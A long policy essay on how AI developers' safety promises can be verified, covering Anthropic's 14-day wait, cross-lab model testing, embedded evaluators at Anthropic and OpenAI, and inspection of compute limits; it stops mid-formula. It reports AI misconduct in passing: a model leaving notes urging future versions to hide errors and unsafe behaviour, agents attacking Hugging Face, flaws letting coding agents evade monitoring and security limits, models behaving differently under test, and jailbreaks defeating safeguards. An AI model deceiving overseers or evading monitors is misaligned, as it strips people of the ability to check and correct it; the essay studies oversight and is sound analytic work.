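The waiting period is the only one of these measures that deals directly with recursive self-improvement. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. In Fearon's terms, the company is tying its hands, because it gives up little now but critics can quote the fixed number if it breaks the promise.

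The terms are fairly loose. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it can use a new model for safety research during the wait. The two-week wait also starts when training ends, so if the company would have spent that time on safety tests anyway, the wait barely delays it.

By waiting, Anthropic loses only the extra help that the new model offers over the previous one, even if it would otherwise have used the new model at once. If the new model would make research 20% faster, Anthropic loses a little over two days of progress in a 14-day wait. If it would double the speed, Anthropic loses seven days. The promise therefore becomes harder to keep as models improve. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

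Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, which is 16% to 23% of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's wait trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic could lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits would delay this by only 84 days. On the same assumptions, the waits Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

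Häggström also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Amodei rejects the premise. He believes that AI can be built safely and that stopping would be wrong because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

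Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step that Anthropic may extend. He argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. This is true, but it does not answer Häggström's complaint that the delay gains too little time. A better defence is that a short trial lets Anthropic find out whether it can separate a model's permitted uses from its forbidden ones, which any longer wait would also require. To reassure rivals, Anthropic would have to publish what it learns and then lengthen the wait.

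### Did rivals slow down in return?

The August pause did not lead to a general halt. Axios observed at the time that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. When Astra came out in September, Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison quotes, placed Astra behind Meta's model on its general index and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Rivals may not have taken advantage of the pause, because companies start work on such models months ahead. But OpenAI's managers could see that the company had paused without a clear lead on that index, and that competitors were still releasing models.

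Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. This is sensible safety policy, but it makes a pause harder for rivals to interpret. If a company restarts after 11 days, they can't tell whether it was careful or just quick unless they know which standard it met.

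OpenAI described the same problem on 30 November, saying that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It gave its September halt as an example, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). It also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this information is competitively sensitive. The promise may be a sincere signal, because OpenAI would give up some competitive advantage by keeping it. However, rivals would learn how capable OpenAI's models are rather than how carefully the company handles them, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such openness can make a race more dangerous.

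## What do joint testing agreements commit the parties to?

Under a joint testing agreement, companies or government institutes test one another's models, or test the same model together. A company might seek such an agreement to learn how careful its rivals are. How much the parties learn depends on a few terms, which they often leave out of their announcements.

### Five terms that decide what a test is worth

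The agreement has to specify which version of a model the testers get. Developers usually keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so findings about an early version may not hold for the version customers use.

Testers who wait for the finished version of a model may have only days to examine it. If they need four weeks and get one, they will probably drop the slowest work first, such as long hacking exercises.

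The third term specifies which safeguards the developer switches off. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 80% of attempts, and a separate filter catches 95% of those answers. With the filter on, testers see dangerous help in 4% of attempts, which is roughly what an ordinary user could get. With the filter off, they see it in 80%, which is what someone who stole the model could get. A company could truthfully report only the 4% figure, but the 80% figure matters more for deciding how well it must guard the weights.

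The parties must also decide who may publish the results. If the developer can veto publication, outsiders can't assume that unpublished tests went well. But the developer will share less if a rival can publish whatever it likes, since the rival may use the results as advertising.

Finally, agreements can differ on whether a bad result obliges anyone to act. The 2023 White House pledges left this open. An agreement could create such a duty with a pause clause, for example one triggered by an outside test, but it would then need someone to settle disputes about the result.

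### The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published results on 27 August. The models were all already public, and each company accessed the other's through an API, the interface outside programmers use to connect their software to a model. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests.

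*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An auditing agent, a version of Opus 4 built to help with any request, carried out most of the testing by playing users in invented situations. It started from 250 prompts and held long conversations with each model. Opus 4 also scored the conversations, nearly always without information on which model was being tested.

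Bowman and colleagues found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's best models, or better, on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When background instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave simulated users detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making drugs and writing spyware, and a simple request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some eventually encouraged users who seemed delusional.

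OpenAI (2025) also found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3, and clearly better than OpenAI's other models, at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but gave more false answers. On tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

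Each company reported that its rival had beaten it on some tests, which is some evidence that the exercise was not only marketing. But the companies risked little, because the models were already on sale and no result could delay a launch. Some of the findings were also out of date when they were published. OpenAI had since released GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, and each company reported that its newer model had improved on some of the weaknesses.

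Neither company publicly committed to repeating the exercise, sharing unreleased models or withholding a model that failed. Anthropic's researchers expected such exercises to remain a small part of their safety testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to scale.

### Would another tester get the same result?

Bowman and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in software they had built for Claude. Partly as a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. The software also could not carry a model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage.

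The results also depended on the choice of auditor. When Anthropic's team used a second agent, which made many short attempts to get harmful answers instead of holding long conversations, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Both companies warned against treating their results as an exact comparison.

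Government testers have had the same difficulty. In late 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes ran its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change a model's scores. This happened even with a model that anyone could download, which meant no developer could give one institute better access than another.

Attaching a promise to a test score is risky because faults in the testing software can change the score. Suppose two companies agree to pause if a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. If the tester's software ruined a tenth of the attempts, a model that would otherwise solve 52% of the tasks would solve only about 47%, and the company could carry on. The parties would have to agree on the software, the number of attempts and the grading before anyone knew the result.

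### Attempts to widen cross-testing in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly reached a more formal agreement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding contract early in the year, the Korean broadcaster SBS reports in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models and agreed not to keep the other's data. The deal would have excluded unreleased models, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*.

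It is unclear whether the companies ever signed the deal. The Information's source did not know whether they had completed it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment. Two later accounts, both second-hand, disagree. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes the talks as still under way in September, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a podcast's claim that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

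A binding contract would have improved on the 2025 exercise by giving each company a right to test. But it would still have covered only models already on sale, so neither company could have used it to catch a dangerous model before release.

The ban on keeping data makes commercial sense because a rival can use a large collection of a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation. But a tester that must delete everything will struggle to defend a disputed finding, so a workable contract would probably have to let it keep the relevant conversations, perhaps with a neutral third party.

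Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, proposed in September 2026 that leading AI companies let competitors run safety tests on their models before release. The group would include xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies, but Musk said that his rivals had not agreed (La Tercera, *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*). Competitors could publicize any problem that a company did not correct. The government would step in only if a company ignored serious warnings, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026). Musk conceded that nobody could impose such a system on China.

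His proposal contains no duty to delay, but it still puts legal pressure on a company. If a company released a model after a rival had raised the alarm, Musk said, "the liability in that case would be enormous", because injured people could show in court that the company knew of the danger. Ehsan points out that this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against joining, since a company that stays out never receives the warning. A law that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of staying out.

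Competitors also have a motive to exaggerate, since a false alarm that delayed the leader's launch would benefit a company three months behind. A company that expected rivals to retaliate with warnings about its own models might keep quiet about real problems. Musk's scheme would need someone neutral to decide which warnings were serious.

OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He gave no details of the work, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), so his statement is not evidence that the companies were testing one another's models.

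Companies also share information without testing each other's models. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could spread a warning quickly, but the member that receives it has to rely on the sender's account, whereas a tester can examine the model directly.

### Agreements with government institutes

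Government institutes have obtained access that companies have not promised one another. The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

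The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations of models before and after release, some in classified settings. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

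These terms are much better than those of the 2025 exercise, except on what happens after a bad result. NIST presents the agreements as a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements" and to keep the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. NIST also gave the number of evaluations without identifying the models or reporting the results, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI saw a particular model before its release, or what it found.

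In an early joint test in autumn 2024, the American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They ran separate but complementary tests on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and compared the model with earlier ones. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model that October, and the institutes published their report about four weeks later.

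Anthropic broke no promise by releasing the model. Other models of the time were also vulnerable to jailbreaks, and a model with limited abilities can do only limited harm even without safeguards. But the public could read about the jailbreaks only after customers were already using the model. If that happened with a more dangerous model, outsiders would have no chance to object before its release.

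Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also depends on companies' consent, so the companies could keep only part of the access pledge made around the Bletchley summit without breaking any law.

The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Models covered | Safeguards during tests | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Public models | Some external filters relaxed | Each tester published, after showing the other its results | No announced duty |
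| Contract discussed by OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Commercial models only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| CAISI agreements, 2026 | Released and unreleased models | Often reduced or removed | No public rule | Voluntary improvements |
| Musk's proposal, 2026 | Models awaiting release | Not specified | Rivals may reveal uncorrected problems | Government steps in if a company ignores serious warnings |

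### What testing adds to a promise

A test can make some promises more credible. If a company has promised not to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, an outside test of the finished model checks almost exactly that promise. Testing before release also means others could learn of a breach sooner, before the model reaches customers, if the testers are allowed to tell them.

Testing is much less useful for checking a promise to slow down. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and shares it with a rival, which spends February testing it and finds nothing wrong. By then the company may be training a successor with three times the computing power. The tests tell the rival nothing about the successor, how many chips it uses or whether AI systems are doing most of the research. To check a pause, the rival would need evidence about chips, training runs and internal use,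 which testing a finished model can't provide.

Anthropic's remaining duty to delay can depend on evidence about close competitors' safeguards. Testing those competitors' unreleased models would supply part of that evidence. But the tests would reveal little about whether a competitor could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights, so Anthropic would also need to know about that competitor's security.

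The less formal benefits are harder to measure. In 2025, researchers at two competing companies agreed on access, ran the tests and exchanged findings before publishing them. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought that shared software and standards would make the next round easier. If an incident later requires the companies to compare evidence within hours, the researchers will already know whom to call and how the other side's tests work. American and Soviet scientists gained similar practical experience in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear explosions.

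Better relations are weak evidence of restraint, though. Researchers who trust each other don't decide when their companies launch a model.

### Can companies punish testers by withdrawing access?

AI companies have cut off rivals' access to their models before. Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude shortly before the two companies published their 2025 test results, over what it considered violations of its terms of service, as SQ Magazine noted. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI reversed the decision in December after SpaceX accepted stronger protections, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

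Both disputes concerned commercial use, and the first did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from publishing their results together that August. They show that access is easy to revoke, but they don't show that companies revoke it to hide bad results. A contract could make revoking access harder by fixing a term, requiring notice and obliging both parties to announce a withdrawal. If everyone knew that testers were due to receive a model in March and the company refused, the refusal would be a warning. Secrecy removes this warning, as it did for the five months before the public learned that the British institute had not seen Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance.

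Legislation would be even firmer, because a company could not decline testing, though it could still be slow or unhelpful. Senators were working in September 2026 on a bill to let the commerce secretary test new models before release, and a separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to submit them to independent evaluators, as InfoCom reports.

The threat of losing access may also affect what testers are willing to write. Suppose a tester hopes to examine ten more of a company's models and thinks a harsh report has a 30% chance of ending the relationship. By publishing it, the tester would lose three future examinations on average. It might tone down the report because it sincerely expects to prevent more harm by keeping its access.

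The 2025 reports offer some evidence against this worry. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 had explained how to turn a pathogen into a weapon, and OpenAI published Claude's high refusal rate and its weakness against jailbreaks. But each company depended on the other's goodwill and saw the other's results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say this exchange was meant to prevent major misunderstandings. That was a sensible precaution, but it also gave both companies a chance to ask for gentler wording, and readers cannot know whether either did.

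CAISI has a conflict of interest of its own, although it doesn't depend on a rival's goodwill. The commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and developing best practices, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it examines. Several testers working separately would help, because a company would find it harder to drop them all and a softened report would be easier to spot next to a franker one. OpenAI moved in this direction in November 2026 by giving four outside groups access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although OpenAI chose all four.

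## Can evaluators inside a company confirm that it keeps its word?

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. If it broke that promise, a rival could not tell by testing the finished model. The evidence would be in the company's usage logs and its researchers' memories. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with continuing access to its staff and systems, could check the logs and interview the researchers.

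### What only an insider can see

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm long before release, while the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

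Training records can show how bad behaviour began. OpenAI has published one example, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. During training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with access to the model's intermediate versions and the scores each attempt earned could investigate which rewards had encouraged this.

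Evaluators can also judge monitoring more easily from inside a company. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine its monitoring system. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions, they found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. Both flaws were in the software around the model, so testing the model alone would probably have missed them.

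An evaluator can also check whether staff follow a stated rule. For example, an evaluator could check compliance with OpenAI's 30-minute limit on investigating serious alerts by comparing the times in the alert records.

Confirming that something never happened is much harder. Suppose one internal session in 100,000 involves a forbidden act. An evaluator who reads 10,000 sessions at random has a 90% chance of missing every case, and would have to read about 300,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Evaluators therefore need AI to do much of the reading. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents with much worse judgment than human researchers.

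### METR's team at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access as the first step of a wider plan to slow the industry down. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this access the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable.

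Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low, and METR assessed that argument in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Such reviews can improve a company's argument, but the reviewer mostly sees what the company has chosen to write down.

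Anthropic announced the new arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

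METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly,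 and disclose redactions and limits on access.

Checking a narrow promise takes far less work than a general audit. One person with the right logs could probably check the 14-day wait in an afternoon. Six people could not carry out a general audit of a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, as security consultant Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

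METR's best-known result on Anthropic concerns recursive self-improvement. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported in its article on Amodei's plan. Outsiders can see how quickly a company's models improve, but not how much AI help contributed.

The estimate compares Anthropic with a version of itself that did not use AI, which nobody can observe. Staff impressions are a poor substitute. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The November figure is therefore better evidence that the effect is large than of its exact size.

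METR's figure also does not show that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated research. The earlier threshold, two years' progress in one, sounds similar to METR's figure, but its baseline was the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Under the threshold in force since July, steady progress does not count, however much AI contributes to it. An evaluator can supply the figure, but Anthropic still decides how to interpret it under its policy.

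### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026 Altman matched Amodei's commitment and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and linked them to the White House accord, which requires an outside assessor. The four groups have different jobs:

- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is only preliminarily agreed.
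- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, is to spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar faults in its models.
- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- **Apollo Research** is to investigate whether models covertly undermine the methods that OpenAI uses to align or control them or their successors, which it calls subversion.

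Apollo's assignment is the most fully described. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post, quotes the four claims they will test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
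3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. One clear counterexample would refute the third claim, but no number of clean records can prove it. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because the lack of visible attempts is much less reassuring if models can hide their reasoning.

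OpenAI will provide code, training data and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any reasoning the models recorded. Apollo can also question intermediate versions of models. But UA.News reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo finds no subversion in one model's records from October, it can conclude little about another model in November.

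OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. Again, it cannot do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers should at least learn that something is missing.

The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that part of the monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

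There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an engineer may be mistaken and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark by its staff. But a reported refusal tells readers less the more often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that a certain lapse occurred, and that OpenAI would always refuse to confirm a real one. If it also refuses 20% of the time when nothing is wrong, a refusal should raise their estimate to 36%. If it refuses 60% of the time in such cases, their estimate should rise to only 16%. A company that refuses routinely can therefore hide a real lapse among the harmless refusals.

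Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI approves, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is a serious weakness because an employee who wants to report a broken promise probably won't want the company to know.

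### Is this employee-like access?

The main terms compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Records for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
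| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, apart from excluded subjects | Approved employees | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information; attestation for what staff say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, notes that OpenAI described METR's task as "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

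On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article does not say where Meinke made this comment, so its account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Apollo is already using its right to describe the limits of its work.

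OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The terms have also improved since the summer. Under the earlier terms, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can now say when redactions affected their conclusions.

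Still, Altman has not yet kept his September promise. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks they may well satisfy the White House accord, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge when it announced them. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI regards the pilot as a first step or as its full obligation.

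### What bank examiners show about independence

Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators place supervisors inside some large banks. These supervisors work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot choose them or refuse to let them in. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their evaluators, and each member of Transluce's embedded team also needs OpenAI's approval. Amodei later proposed writing embedded evaluators into law, which could make their position more like that of bank supervisors.

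Even public examiners can become too close to the firms they supervise, a problem called regulatory capture. Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs from inside. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the regulator's standards. Segarra said her superiors pressed her to soften this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, but denied that the finding was the reason. A court dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without settling what had happened. The public could hear some of the dispute only because she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on that year.

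Goldman did not employ Segarra. The pressure she described came from her own managers, who had to keep working with the bank. Her case shows that refusing a company's money does not by itself make an evaluator independent. An AI evaluator's managers have a similar reason to avoid conflict if their organisation needs access from the developer for its next study.

Payment can make this worse, and most of the evaluators try to avoid it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire looks less independent. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly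 declined, which counts somewhat in its favour.

OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Rotating staff would also help, because an evaluator who will soon move on has less reason to protect a friendship. Krell says examiners of large banks already rotate. METR's right to publish is a stronger protection than Segarra had. But METR can apply pressure mainly by publishing, whereas a bank regulator can also give orders.

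### What can an evaluator do about a breach?

Suppose METR finds that Anthropic's researchers used a new model to improve its successor on day five of the 14-day wait. Anthropic might reply that the work was safety research, which its promise allows, or that the model did not advance the frontier. METR could publish its conclusion anyway. Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so it might ask METR to remove some of the evidence. METR could then call the redaction unjustified, but readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing what was removed.

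If Transluce had a dispute with OpenAI about access or redactions, it would first raise it with its contact at the company. It could then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so rivals would not learn the details of a breach involving one of those models, even though the committee would.

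None of the evaluators has said it can stop a training run or a release. They can leave and explain why, but then they can no longer see what the company does next. Publication may also come too late for rivals to respond, since Apollo's pilot alone lasts four months and OpenAI's rules provide for a disclosure period before assessors publish. Companies could shorten this delay by letting an evaluator state each month whether the company has kept a particular promise. The statement need not reveal trade secrets or how far ahead the company is, and if it were late or missing, rivals would know to ask why.

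## Could a broken agreement to limit training be detected?

An embedded evaluator can check a company's promises only if the company gives it access and the right records. Suppose several companies or countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic on a chip. One that decides to cheat will try to hide the evidence from inspectors.

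A party to the agreement could hide a breach by carrying out the forbidden training openly but describing it falsely, for instance as two unrelated runs below the limit. It could also leave the run out of its records and claim that the chips were idle or serving customers, or it could train in a data centre that nobody else knows about. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that declared runs stay within the limit, that known data centres are not used for undeclared training, and that no large secret data centre exists.

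For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They concluded that states could eventually check an agreement to limit training by six largely independent methods, even if a government were determined to hide a breach. But they expect that a cheating state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, because many of the devices these methods need have yet to be built or stress-tested.

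### How long does a forbidden run take?

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, or roughly 40% of its theoretical peak. On 10,000 of these chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. On 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. The shorter figure is realistic for the leading companies, since OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra.

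Inspectors who visited every 90 days would see the slow run at least three times. But a company that started the fast run the day after a visit could finish three such runs before the next one. Surprise visits work better, although they need to be frequent:

| Chips | Length of the run | Average gap between surprise visits for a 95% chance of catching it in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 97 days |
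| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1 day |

Even these figures hold only if inspectors would recognise a forbidden run when they saw it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. Inspectors therefore need reliable records that outlast the run, so that an inspector who arrives in March can still discover a run that ended in January. More frequent visits then catch violations sooner, which gives a cheat less time to benefit before others respond.

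### Records that let an inspector reconstruct a run

Shavit's design relies on firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. At random moments, the firmware copies whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. It then computes a hash, a short code that identifies those weights, and stores it where the chip's owner can't alter it. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in weights from a permitted model just before each copy.

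The developer keeps a transcript of each run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes of model weights stored on them. For every hash, the developer must produce a transcript of a training run that would have led to those weights. To hide a forbidden run, it would have to invent a training history that produced the same weights. Shavit thinks this would probably be very difficult, but has not proved it.

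Inspectors would have to repeat selected parts of the training run, because repeating all of it would cost as much as the original and the result might not match exactly. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data that could fool such partial checks as an unsolved research problem.

Inspectors need to examine surprisingly few chips. Let u be the share of the owner's chips that took part in the illegal run, f the average number of copies per chip per day, and T the length of the run in days. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must examine at least s chips in every period of Tₘ days, where

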